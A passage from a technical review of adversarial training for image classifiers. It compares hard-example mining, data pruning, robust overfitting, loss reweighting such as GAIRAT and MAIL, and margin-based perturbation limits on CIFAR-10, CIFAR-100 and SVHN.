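On CIFAR-10, HAM greatly improved the scores of the weakest classes and barely changed those of the strongest. The best class scored about 66% with full training and 67% with HAM, calculated by adding the gap to the worst-class score. On SVHN, every accuracy figure rose, but the gap between the best and worst classes did not close. HAM helped little on CIFAR-100, even though Lin and colleagues added some training on unaltered images. They suspect that 500 images per class are too few to discard any. HAM also cut the time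 per epoch on CIFAR-10 from 142 seconds to 78.

In the same comparison, CFA, which adjusts the training settings for each class, averaged 55.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost 4 points more than HAM, but its accuracy on the worst class was slightly lower than HAM's, at 33.6%.

The 8.6-point lead over full training is probably inflated. The full-training score of 43.4% is 8 points below the score of Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18, which did about as well under PGD as HAM. The likely reason is robust overfitting. Lin and colleagues' full-training run ended its 120 epochs at 43.50%, which nearly matches the score in the comparison, so they seem to have tested the final checkpoint rather than the best one. A baseline with early stopping might have removed most of the lead in average robust accuracy.

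In one of the HAM paper's own controls, which dropped the hard examples and kept the easy ones, robust accuracy was 47.1%, lower than with HAM but 3.7 points higher than with training on all examples. If discarding either kind of example beats using all of them, some of the gain must come from something other than the choice of which examples to keep, and slower overfitting is the obvious candidate.

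The result for the worst class is harder to dismiss. HAM reached 35.8% there, while the reversed method reached only 16.1% and dropping 10% to 40% of the examples at random gave at most 16.5%. The random runs are an imperfect control, though, because they did not use HAM's weights and probably dropped fewer images than HAM did. In the compute units used earlier, full training takes 23 units per image. HAM takes about 7 units per image to run three steps and check the answer, plus another 17 for each hard image. A time saving of 45% would then mean that only about a third of the images were hard and that HAM dropped the rest.

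Dropping examples may also be less important than Lin and colleagues suggest. In a preliminary test, they dropped the easiest 10%, 20% or 30% of attacked images, ranked by the model's confidence. Robust accuracy on the worst class rose from 14.2% to 17.2%, 15.0% and 14.8%, respectively. The much larger gain with the complete method must come from dropping far more images, from the weights, or from both, and their experiments don't separate the two effects.

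To explain why easy examples might do harm, Lin and colleagues compared the gradients of easy and hard attacked images pair by pair and found an average cosine similarity of −0.11. A negative value means that an update that helps one image tends to hurt the other. The conflict is mild, and it doesn't show which kind of example to discard. They also point out that the classes with the most easy examples are the most robust. That is close to true by definition, since an easy example is one the model still classifies correctly after the first three steps of an attack.

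### Why mining works when the fixed hard set fails

Both methods train only on hard examples, but HAM avoids the drop in robust accuracy that Lee and colleagues saw. The 50 epochs of full training at the start certainly help. When Lin and colleagues ran HAM from the first epoch, training was unstable and had difficulty converging, and the best starting point was between epochs 40 and 60, just before the first cut in the learning rate. But the initial training may not fully explain the difference, because Lee and colleagues also gave their network a long period of mixed training before switching to the hard half.

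A more important difference is probably that HAM reselects its training examples in every epoch. If the network becomes less robust to attacks on cars, attacks succeed on more car images within three steps, and those images return to training. With a fixed hard set, the discarded easy images never return, so the network can lose what it could learn only from them.

The method of Mendonça and colleagues offers some support. It also chooses new hard examples in each batch, and does so from the start of training, yet its robust accuracy stayed far above chance when Asante and colleagues reran it. The comparison is loose because the method's batches also contain unaltered images.

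The kind of hard image also matters. The fixed sets contain the images with the worst record over a whole training run, and mislabelled and unrecognisable images are concentrated among them. HAM's hard group includes such images too, but also ordinary ones near the decision boundary. No study here compares a fixed hard set with a changing one of the same size in the same set-up, so the relative importance of these differences is unknown.

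### Keeping the easy part

If a small set of the hardest images is the worst choice, the easiest images might be the best one. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, propose exactly this. Their method, EasyCore, scores each image by its average input gradient norm over the N epochs of a preliminary training run:

$$\mathrm{AIGN}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_x\, \ell_i(x,y)\big\|_2$$

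where ℓᵢ is the loss at epoch i. PGD follows this same gradient, so a high score means that small changes to the pixels raise the loss quickly. EasyCore keeps the images with the lowest scores and discards the rest for good.

EasyCore's most publicised result, a gain of more than 7 points on CIFAR-100, comes from ordinary training without any attacks. With 60% of the images kept, EasyCore scored 31.88% under attack, compared with 24.45% for a random 60%. That attack could change each colour value by at most 8/2550, which is a tenth of the usual limit and smaller than a single step in a stored colour value, so the result provides little evidence of robustness in the usual sense. The advantage was also inconsistent, since a random 20% of CIFAR-10 did better than the easiest 20%.

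Ramesh and colleagues also tested EasyCore with adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18 using TRADES with a perturbation limit of 8/255, then attacked it with twenty-step PGD at the same limit. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Share of images kept | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, easiest | CIFAR-100, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.41% | 23.83% | 11.94% | 7.04% |
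| 20% | 38.71% | 36.27% | 19.90% | 14.05% |
| 40% | 44.50% | 42.46% | 23.52% | 19.15% |
| 60% | 48.01% | 46.27% | 25.53% | 22.40% |

The easiest images beat a random set of the same size every time. In the 20% row for CIFAR-10, which uses 10,000 images like the subsets above, the easiest images reach 38.71%, only 2.4 points more than random images. Lee and colleagues got a similar result, 39.56%, from their easiest 10,000 images with a different network, score and attack. Training on the easiest images is therefore slightly better than training on random ones, while training on the hardest loses nearly all the accuracy.

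The advantage of the easiest images also shrinks as the subset grows. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, with adversarial training at 4/255, the easiest images led by 3.2 points when Ramesh and colleagues kept 5% of the data and trailed by 1.1 when they kept 40%. Robust accuracy rose with every increase in the share kept, so training on more images is better when that is feasible.

Liu and colleagues trained models on increasingly large sets of CIFAR-10 images, starting with the easiest 10,000 and adding the next easiest 10,000 at a time up to the full 50,000. The larger sets gave better models only with early stopping. Without it, the harder images led to robust overfitting. They similarly conclude that hard images are useful in adversarial training and that simply removing them is not the best way to deal with them.

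In *A Data-Centric Approach for Improving Adversarial Training*, Azizmalayeri, Zarei and colleagues (2023) removed between 100 and 600 images, at most about 1% of CIFAR-10, before running PGD adversarial training at 8/255 on the rest. They split the data into four parts, trained a network on three, and scored each image in the fourth by the probability the network gave its correct class. They then removed the images with the lowest scores.

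Without removal, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.42%. It rose to 49.74% with 500 images removed but fell to 47.06% with 200 removed. Much of this variation is probably chance, since there is no reason why removing 200 bad images should hurt and removing 500 should help. Repeated runs without removal had a standard deviation of 0.54 points, and removing 500 was the best of six settings. Removing the 100 worst images, chosen again in each epoch, gave 49.66%. Keeping those 100 but training on them unaltered gave 48.44%, about the same as without removal.

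On SVHN, Azizmalayeri and colleagues report a bigger improvement, from 83.21% to 88.51% after removing 300 images. But their starting figure is about 30 points higher than those Lee and colleagues and Lin and colleagues got on the same dataset under PGD at 8/255, so their attack probably missed many adversarial examples. If it did, the gain may not be real.

Most of these pruning methods don't save compute, because ranking the images takes so much. The four-part scoring needs four preliminary networks. *PUMA* (2024) compares pruning the easiest images with pruning the hardest from a combined set of CIFAR-10 and a million generated images. It ranks them using a network of the same design as the new one, adversarially trained on the same data. Each epoch then contains 50,000 images, so pruning changes which images the new network sees but doesn't shorten its training. EasyCore is the only one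 of these fixed selections likely to use less compute than training on everything, because it can take its scores from one ordinary training run and reuse them for other networks.

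## Whether hard or easy examples cause robust overfitting

Several gains in the last section appeared only in the final version of a network, so they may come from less robust overfitting, which is the fall in robust accuracy on test data late in training. Researchers disagree about which examples cause this fall. Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues attribute it to hard examples, as do Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, attribute it to examples with a small loss. The fall disappeared when they left out these examples but continued when they left out examples with a large loss. The two findings are probably compatible, because an image can have a large loss for most of training and a small one by the end.

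### Late in training, the network fits the hardest images

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255. They sorted the training images into ten groups by average loss over the run and plotted the loss of four groups at each epoch. Early in training, loss fell much faster for the easiest tenth than for the other groups. Late in training, it fell fastest for the harder groups, including the hardest tenth, while the network's error on attacked test images rose. Similarly, the last layer before the output at first responded strongly only to easy images, and its response to hard images caught up late in the run.

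Lee and colleagues saw the same thing with the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest images. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hardest images and fall on test images. Accuracy on the easiest images didn't change. Both the rise and the fall were weaker with smaller attack limits.

This evidence is only about timing. Cutting the learning rate lets the network fit everything more closely, so fitting the hard images could be a symptom of overfitting rather than its cause. Lee and colleagues' memorisation test, described in the last section, suggests that fitting the hardest images teaches a network little about similar images, but it doesn't show that fitting them damages performance on ordinary images.

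### Removing hard images before training

Dong, Liu and Shang ran a more direct test. They scored each image by its learning stability, the share of epochs in which the network classified it correctly under attack:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{t : f_t(x+\delta) = y\}\big|$$

Here f_t is the network at epoch t and T is the number of epochs. They ranked the images by this score in ten separate runs and averaged the ranks. Then they trained new networks from scratch, removing more and more images, either the least stable first or the same number at random. The random runs are needed for comparison because a smaller training set would normally make overfitting worse.

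On CIFAR-10, removing about 30% of the images, starting with the least stable, eliminated robust overfitting. With TRADES, it took about 50%. Removing images at random usually left the overfitting in place, whatever the size of the training set. With standard adversarial training, removing the least stable 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny ImageNet lowered the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one point.

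Dong, Liu and Shang looked at the least stable images and concluded that these are "not simply label noise". Many of the images are ambiguous, and the researchers cite a study that found only a small share of wrong labels in the standard datasets. A later paper from the same group did connect robust overfitting with label noise. According to Lee and colleagues, it attributes the overfitting to noise together with a shift in the data distribution, and uses a second network's predictions to reduce it. The two positions need not conflict, because an attack can make an ambiguous picture of a ship look like a plane, and the label "ship" then fits the attacked picture badly even though it was right for the original.

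Dong, Liu and Shang suggest that the damage occurs when an attacked image of a ship has real features of a plane and the network must still answer "ship". The network learns to disregard those features, and then it recognises actual planes less well. To test this, they trained the best version of an adversarially trained network for 30 more epochs with attacks aimed at a single class. When most attacks pushed images towards "plane", robust accuracy on planes dropped well below its level in the runs aimed at other classes, while the other classes did about equally well. They found similar patterns for cars and ships. When they trained only on the stable images, the difference was insignificant.

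This is the best evidence that hard images do harm, because it includes a random-removal control and a test of the mechanism. Its main weakness is that the benefit of removing hard images depends on network size. In runs at 12/255, the gain from removing the least stable 20% shrank as the networks got deeper, and became a loss for WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks can apparently learn something useful from images that only hinder small ones.

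### Why harder training data could generalise worse

Liu and colleagues also prove a result about a simple linear classifier. Each example is a list of m numbers with a label y of +1 or −1, and it belongs to one of K groups:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,r_k\,\eta,\; I)$$

All groups share the direction η, which separates the two classes. The number r_k is the distance of each class's centre from the midpoint, so a small r_k means a hard group whose classes overlap more. Suppose adversarial training uses n examples from group l alone. The expected error under an attack of size ε, on test data from all the groups, is then

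$$R(r_l,\varepsilon) = \sum_{k} p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l) - \varepsilon\big)$$

where p_k is the share of group k in the test data and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The factor g(r_l) measures how closely the learned direction matches η, with 1 for a perfect match. It rises with r_l, because noise hides the difference between the classes less when they are far apart. Training on an easier group therefore gives a lower robust error.

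For example, suppose half of the test examples have r = 2 and half have r = 4, and that g is 0.9 after training on easy examples and 0.6 after training on hard ones. Without an attack, the test error is 1.8% after easy training and 6.2% after hard training. Under an attack with ε = 1, the errors rise to 10.8% and 25.1%. The attack widens the gap from about 4 percentage points to about 14, and Liu and colleagues prove that the gap grows with ε in general.

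The conditions are strict. The attack uses an ℓ2 limit, the training set must be separable even under attack, and m must exceed 10n log n + n − 1, so each example must have far more dimensions than there are training examples. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet the last condition, since its images have 3,072 dimensions and its training set has 50,000 images. The proof that the gap grows also needs r_k g(r_l) to be larger than ε for every group. Liu and colleagues derive this from separability, but with so many dimensions, noise alone can make a training set separable, so this is an extra assumption. The proof needs it because an attack strong enough to fool both classifiers every time would close the gap.

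Even when its conditions hold, the theorem compares two fully trained classifiers, each trained on a single group of examples. This comparison matches the experiments on small subsets, but it doesn't explain why a network trained on all examples gets worse late in training. The theorem's hard examples also contain the correct signal in a weaker form, and the theorem doesn't imply that adding them to easy examples would do harm.

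A second theorem, for general networks, comes closer to robust overfitting. It uses the quantity

$$\gamma_k = \sigma_k^2 + h_k^2 - C_k$$

for each group k. C_k is the current training loss under attack, h_k measures how far the attack can move the network's output, and σ_k² is the part of the label that nobody could predict from the image. Once γ_k is positive, the network's Lipschitz constant, its greatest steepness, must exceed a bound that grows with γ_k. Early in training, C_k is so large for the hard groups that γ_k is negative and the bound doesn't apply. Late in training, every C_k is near zero, and the groups with the least predictable labels set the highest bound.

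The theorem fits the order of events that Liu and colleagues observed, but it defines a hard group as one with unpredictable labels, and a photograph can be difficult without its label being ambiguous. A steep network also isn't necessarily easy to fool on test images, since it may be steep elsewhere. Liu and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the steepness of networks trained at 8/255. It was about 145,000 for the easiest 10,000 images, 936,000 for a random 10,000 and 5.7 million for the hardest 10,000. This order agrees with the theorem, though the theorem gives a lower limit on steepness, not an upper one.

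### A model in which hard examples have nothing robust to teach

Lee and colleagues explain the harm differently. They first prove, for a linear two-class model, that an attack makes hard examples disproportionately harder. For instance, if a hard example has a score of 1 in favour of the correct class and an easy one has a score of 4, their gradients have sizes 0.27 and 0.02. An attack that lowers both scores by 1 raises the gradients to 0.50 and 0.05, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.45. The proof assumes that the model gets both examples right, that all inputs have about the same length, and that the attack is smaller than the average of the two scores. In trained networks, they also found that raising the attack limit greatly increased the error on hard images but barely changed it on easy ones.

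In their main model, each example has three kinds of feature. The table gives the average value of each, where y is the label and β is between 0 and 1.

| Feature | Normal example | Hard example in training | Unseen hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | ηy | 0 | 0 |
| Non-robust (many) | βηy | βηy | βηy |
| Memorised | 0 | ηy | βηy |

In this model η is a number, not a direction. The attack limit ε lies between βη and η, so an attack can reverse the non-robust features but not the robust one. The memorised feature represents whatever lets a network recognise a particular training image. This feature withstands attack in training but not on new images.

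Adversarial training gives the non-robust features a weight of zero, because the attack would use them to cause errors. With m normal and n hard examples, it weights the robust and memorised features in the ratio m to n. Lee and colleagues prove that robust accuracy falls on both normal and hard test examples as n grows. Clean accuracy falls on normal examples but rises on hard ones.

Most of this follows from the assumption that hard examples contain no robust feature. Training on them therefore can't make the model robust, and any weight the model gives to the memorised feature is wasted on new images. The theorems also assume that the classifier adds a fixed, non-zero constant, called the bias, to every score. The two classes are equally common and mirror each other, so the best bias is zero, and with zero bias the number of hard examples has no effect on normal accuracy. Finally, the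 derivation lets the attacker change a feature only where it isn't zero. If the attacker could also change the memorised feature on normal examples, and a fifth of the examples were hard, training would give that feature no weight unless η were more than five times ε.

Lee and colleagues support the assumption with the memorisation test and with the failure of adversarial training on hard images alone. But at a limit of 2/255, their network trained only on hard images had more than twice the robust accuracy of guessing, so those images must contain some features that survive a weak attack. When Lee and colleagues removed hard images late in training at 8/255, robust accuracy rose until about 20% were gone and then declined, so they were eventually discarding useful images. They acknowledge that real images don't divide neatly into two kinds, and their label-smoothing remedy uses a version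 of the model in which the robust feature weakens gradually as difficulty increases. The strict assumption may be nearly true of the very hardest images under the usual attack, but it can't be true of all the images in the harder half.

### Removing small-loss images during training

Yu and colleagues first trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with attack limits from 0 to 10/255. With weak attacks, most training images had a small loss and the model showed no robust overfitting. It did overfit with strong attacks, and the losses then varied widely from small to large. Either the small-loss or the large-loss images could have been responsible, so they removed each group in turn, at a limit of 8/255.

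In one set of runs, they removed images in various ranges of small loss from the start of training, and robust overfitting disappeared. In the other, they removed images in various ranges of large loss, and robust overfitting remained. They waited until about epoch 100 to remove the large-loss images, just before overfitting normally begins, because removing them earlier would have made training unstable. They got similar results on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with WideResNet-34-10, and with an ℓ2 limit of 128/255. They published all of these runs as curves, with no table of accuracies.

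Yu and colleagues then divided the small-loss images into those that already had a small loss before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and those whose loss became small only afterwards. Most of the overfitting came from the second group. Yu and colleagues suggest that the network had by then become robust enough to make the attacks on these images comparatively weak.

Small-loss images can include ones that the network still gets wrong under attack. In the training method they built on this finding, they count a loss as small if it is below 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, or below 4.0 on CIFAR-100. A loss of 1.5 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of 22%, and a loss of 4.0 means 2%.

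The method raises small losses instead of discarding the images, to avoid shrinking the training set. One version scales each small loss up to the threshold, so an image with a loss of 0.1 has 15 times its usual effect on the update. The other briefly shifts the network's weights to raise the small losses and computes the update at the shifted weights. The table compares both versions with full adversarial training and with the older adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which shifts the weights to raise the loss on all images. Each cell gives the best and last robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

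| Method | PGD-20 (best / last) | AutoAttack (best / last) |
|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial training | 52.29% / 44.43% | 47.99% / 42.08% |
| Multiplying small losses | 56.90% / 56.87% | 28.12% / 26.93% |
| Shifting weights against small losses | 58.48% / 57.65% | 50.70% / 50.32% |
| AWP, shifting weights against all losses | 55.54% / 54.64% | 49.94% / 49.69% |

Multiplying the small losses nearly eliminated the late fall in robust accuracy, but the resulting network had only 28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues had expected this weakness and used that version only to check the cause of the fall. Shifting the weights worked much better, but AWP also kept the fall under AutoAttack to 0.25 points without singling out small-loss images. The method's success is therefore weak evidence that those images cause robust overfitting. The removal experiments are better evidence,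 though they lack a control that drops the same number of images at random.

### Two measures of difficulty

Liu and colleagues average each example's loss over the whole training run, while Yu and colleagues use its value at one point in training. Suppose one image has a loss of 3.0 for the first 100 epochs and 0.3 for the next 100, and another has 0.3 throughout. The first averages 1.65 and may well rank among the hard images, while the second is easy. By the last epoch both have a loss of 0.3, so a rule based on current loss would treat them the same.

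Networks trained only on easy images show little robust overfitting, which suggests that images that are easy throughout training don't cause it. Liu and colleagues saw no late fall in robust test accuracy after training on the easiest 10,000 images, and Dong, Liu and Shang saw almost none with the more stable half of CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues' division of the small-loss images also supports this, because most of the overfitting came from images whose loss became small late in training. These are probably much the same images that the other three groups call hard. Nobody in this dispute has checked the overlap image by image, which would only require recording the average loss of every image that Yu and colleagues' rule removes.

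The timing of the removal also explains part of the disagreement. The algorithm that Yu and colleagues describe identifies small-loss images anew in each batch, so a hard image stays in training while its loss is large and drops out once the network has begun to fit it. Removing small-loss images therefore also stops the network from memorising hard ones.

Their failure to stop overfitting by removing large-loss images is harder to explain if hard images cause it. They may have removed too few. Dong, Liu and Shang had to remove about 30% of CIFAR-10 before the fall vanished. When Lee and colleagues left out only the hardest 10% from the start, the final network improved, but it still did worse than a network of the same design trained on all the data in another run. Removing only the images with the largest losses at epoch 100 would leave many moderately hard images for the network to memorise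 afterwards.

### A smaller fall or a higher peak

With early stopping, the peak robust accuracy is what matters, and removing hard images raises it only slightly. In experiments by Dong, Liu and Shang at 8/255, removing the least stable 20% of images raised the best AutoAttack score negligibly with standard adversarial training, from 48.12% to 48.24%, and from 48.18% to 49.35% with TRADES. Liu and colleagues found that adding harder images improved the peak, so these images can be useful early in training even if they do harm later.

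The choice of attack also affects these comparisons. Dong, Liu and Shang found that networks trained on all the images scored about 2 points higher under PGD than networks trained without the least stable 20%, but did no better under AutoAttack. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 late in training, the PGD score fell from 56.44% to 56.18%, but the score under their stronger adaptive attack rose from 51.80% to 52.56%. Testing only with PGD will therefore tend to overstate the benefit of training on hard images.

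### Consequences for selecting examples

The evidence suggests that robust overfitting comes mainly from fitting images that were hard for most of the run. The strongest support is that removing unstable images had a different effect from removing random ones, and that training on easy images alone did not cause overfitting. Yu and colleagues' removal results fit this explanation if the images whose loss became small late in training are mostly the hard ones, which is likely but untested.

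A rule that always picks the images with the highest current loss is risky late in training, because it keeps selecting images that the network can only memorise. Picking the images nearest the decision boundary doesn't avoid the problem, since Dong, Liu and Shang found that unstable images tend to lie there too. Anyone using either rule should combine it with early stopping.

Yu and colleagues' results suggest dropping an image once the network has fitted it. Hard adversarial example mining, the method from the last section, does something similar by discarding images that are still classified correctly after three attack steps. This may be why it did so much better than a full-training run that had probably overfitted. In the same study, a reverse control that dropped the hard images also beat full training, as Liu and colleagues' account would predict. A trainer could combine the two ideas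 by dropping images that the network has already fitted and those with a poor record over many epochs, leaving the ones it is still learning. None of these groups tested such a rule.

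## Giving hard examples more or less weight instead of a cut-off

Any rule that drops images needs a line between those it keeps and those it drops, and two nearly identical images can fall on opposite sides of it. Weights remove the line. The trainer attacks every image and multiplies its loss by a number w:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big), \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

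Here n is the number of images in the batch, and the last condition keeps the average weight at 1. Full adversarial training gives every image a weight of 1. A cut-off is the special case in which every weight is either 0 or 1 before rescaling. Training only on hard images gives the easy ones a weight of 0, while pruning removes hard images by giving them a weight of 0.

A weight formula can look gradual and still act like a cut-off. Suppose two images in a batch of ten have a weight of 1 and the other eight have a weight of 0.00005. Rescaling the weights to average 1 gives the first two about 5 each and leaves the others near zero, so the update is almost the same as if the trainer had dropped those eight.

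### Weights based on attack steps

GAIRAT comes close to a cut-off, because it gives almost no weight to an image that the model still classifies correctly after all ten PGD steps. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images got weights below 0.2.

Cross-entropy already gives hard images larger gradients, so extra weights need a justification. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* gives two. First, a network's capacity is limited. A ResNet-18 easily fits all its unaltered training images but hardly reaches zero error on attacked ones in 100 epochs, so its capacity should be used on images near the boundary. Second, adversarial training teaches the network to prevent large losses, which makes the size of the loss a poorer guide to which images matter. The paper also attributes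 robust overfitting to the growing number of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, whereas Lee and colleagues and Liu and colleagues attribute it to the hard ones.

On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-32-10, GAIRAT raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81% at the best checkpoint, and clean accuracy fell only from 86.92% to 85.75%. The gain was still 4.3 points under a PGD attack with 40 steps and five random starts.

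### How reweighting can mislead a gradient attack

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, removed the gain by changing PGD to multiply the network's logits by 10 before computing the loss. This doesn't change which class has the highest logit, so the network gives the same answers, but it changes the gradient that the attack follows. GAIRAT's robust accuracy at the last checkpoint fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. Full adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 46.73% under ordinary PGD, and the same change made the attack weaker against it.

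The reason lies in how the cross-entropy gradient combines the wrong classes. With respect to the image, it is

$$\nabla_x\,\ell = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x\big(f_j - f_y\big)$$

The attack pushes the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0, the strongest rival 0.8, and the eight other classes 0. The rival then accounts for only 22% of the total push, although it is by far the easiest class to reach, and the other eight account for the rest. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes them to 10, 8 and 0, which raises the rival's share to 99.7%.

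Reweighting probably creates this situation because images with almost no weight do little to train the network to raise the correct logit well above the others. The change in the gradient's direction is a likelier explanation for the effect of scaling than the stronger gradient Hitaj and colleagues describe, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Training can instead make the logits so large that p_y rounds to 1. Every term in the sum then vanishes, and PGD has no direction to follow.

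AutoAttack reveals the problem because one of its losses doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Running PGD for longer doesn't reveal it, and Hitaj and colleagues note that GAIRAT's score barely moved even with 200 small steps. Three groups compared GAIRAT with full adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under both PGD and AutoAttack. The third comparison is in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* by Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024).

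| Study and network | Full training (PGD / AutoAttack) | GAIRAT (PGD / AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 48.91% / 44.90% | 54.81% / 33.35% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, WideResNet-32-10 | 49.43% / 48.46% | 58.74% / 40.30% |
| Gao and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 51.16% / 48.57% | 56.29% / 32.57% |
| Gao and colleagues, WideResNet-32-10 | 53.13% / 46.21% | 62.74% / 44.63% |
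| Fakorede and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.12% / 51.92% | 60.76% / 42.29% |

In every row, GAIRAT leads under PGD but trails under AutoAttack, usually by 8 points or more. The smallest deficit, in the fourth row, may come from a copying error, since Gao and colleagues list the same GAIRAT score for a different attack. A GAIRAT network trained with additional images had scored 59% under AutoAttack, but that doesn't show how much the example weights contributed, because extra images raise robust accuracy on their own.

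The GAIRAT paper concedes that the method doesn't withstand all attacks equally well, and argues that no defence trained on one attack can be expected to. But full adversarial training also uses only PGD, and it lost far less accuracy when the attack changed. Gao and colleagues also trained GAIRAT on the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which tries to reduce the gap between the correct class's score and that of its strongest rival, and it was still weak against CW.

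Their own explanation is that an image's vulnerability depends on the attack. The 10,000 images most vulnerable to PGD were not the same 10,000 as those most vulnerable to CW, so weights based on one attack neglect images that the other can break. They therefore set a floor. If the weights on an image's attacked versions add up to less than a constant C, the unaltered image gets the difference:

$$\Big[\,C - \sum_{j} w_{j}\Big]_+ L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \sum_{j} w_{j}\,L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_{j}),y\big)$$

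Here j runs over the attacks used in training, and the plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. This is a graded version of selective adversarial training, because training on a safe image shifts gradually from its attacked version to the unaltered one instead of dropping the image from the batch. Under AutoAttack, it reached 48.60% on ResNet-18, compared with 48.57% for full adversarial training, and 46.13% compared with 46.21% on the larger network. The floor prevented the drop in accuracy seen with GAIRAT, but the weights brought no gain over full adversarial training.

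### Weights based on the margin

Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced the step count with the probability margin on the attacked image, using the sigmoid weight described earlier. They tested this method, MAIL, with the standard loss, TRADES and MART as base losses. The table gives averages over five runs for the standard loss and TRADES.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 (clean / AutoAttack) | WideResNet-32-10 (clean / AutoAttack) |
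|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial training | 84.86% / 44.90% | 87.80% / 48.46% |
| The same with margin weights | 84.52% / 44.22% | 84.83% / 47.10% |
| TRADES | 84.00% / 48.10% | 86.36% / 53.40% |
| TRADES with margin weights | 81.84% / 50.60% | 84.00% / 53.90% |

Margin weights did much less harm than step counts, but they still lowered robust accuracy with the standard loss. Fakorede and colleagues found a larger deficit on WideResNet-34-10, where MAIL scored 47.11% compared with 51.92% for full training. With TRADES, the weights raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points on the small network and 0.5 on the large one, but lowered clean accuracy by more than 2 points on both. This may be little more than the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With MART on ResNet-18, the weights lowered robust accuracy from 48.40% to 47.20% and raised clean accuracy from 82.28% to 84.12%.

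The settings may partly explain why the standard and TRADES versions differ. For the standard loss, Wang, Liu and colleagues set the slope γ to 10 and the threshold β to −0.5. An image with a margin of −1 then has a weight of 0.99 before rescaling, while one exactly on the boundary has 0.007, so every image that the network still classifies correctly under attack gets almost no weight. With TRADES, they used a slope of 2 and a threshold of 0, which gives weights between 0.12 and 0.88. TRADES also keeps the ordinary loss on every unaltered image at full weight, so the version that held up under AutoAttack keeps easy images in training. The settings can't fully explain the difference, though, because the MART version used the same slope and threshold as the TRADES version and still lost robust accuracy.

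*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) also concludes that earlier reweighting methods fail against stronger attacks, and proposes a weight that reportedly avoids this failure.

### Weaker attacks on hard examples

Other methods make hard images easier for the network to fit. Liu and colleagues point out that several successful remedies for robust overfitting do this implicitly, by adapting either the attacked image or its label to the network's ability.

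Friendly adversarial training adapts the attack to each image by stopping PGD as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or a few steps later. An image that the network keeps classifying correctly gets all ten steps, while one misclassified at the third step gets three or slightly more. In the second case, the network trains on an example just beyond the decision boundary instead of the worst one PGD can find.

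In the ResNet-18 comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues, friendly training raised clean accuracy from 84.86% to 87.97% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 44.90% to 43.90%. On WideResNet-32-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points and again lowered robust accuracy by 1.0. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports larger changes, a gain of 3.3 points and a loss of 3.2, but it took the friendly-training result from another paper and ran the baseline itself. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024), however, found that friendly training had slightly higher AutoAttack accuracy than TRADES, as well as higher clean accuracy. Most of this evidence suggests that friendly training does improve clean accuracy but slightly reduces robustness.

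Instance-adaptive methods vary the perturbation limit ε from example to example. An early method, IAAT, starts each image with a large limit and adjusts it according to whether PGD succeeds. MMA searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the network and trains at that distance. In tests by Fakorede and colleagues, MMA beat full training by a point under PGD but scored 44.52% under AutoAttack, 7.4 points below full training.

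Their own method computes the limit directly from the probability margin d on the unaltered image:

$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\, e^{\alpha\, d(x_i)}$$

With the CIFAR-10 settings of ε = 8/255 and α = 0.58, an image on the decision boundary gets the usual limit of 8/255. A confidently misclassified image, with a margin near −1, gets about 4.5/255, and a confidently correct one gets about 14.3/255. Easy images therefore face stronger attacks in training than in the test. Because large limits make training difficult, the first 80 of 110 epochs use 4/255 for every image.

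| Network and dataset | Full training (clean / AutoAttack) | Margin-based limits (clean / AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.10% / 47.95% | 83.78% / 49.96% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 86.21% / 51.92% | 86.82% / 54.16% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 92.27% / 45.94% | 91.45% / 49.73% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 48.83% / 17.91% | 51.21% / 19.75% |

These figures are averages over three runs whose results varied little, and the baselines are reasonably strong. Fakorede and colleagues also found gains when they added the limits to TRADES (53.06% to 54.38% on the large network) and to adversarial weight perturbation (53.92% to 56.02%).

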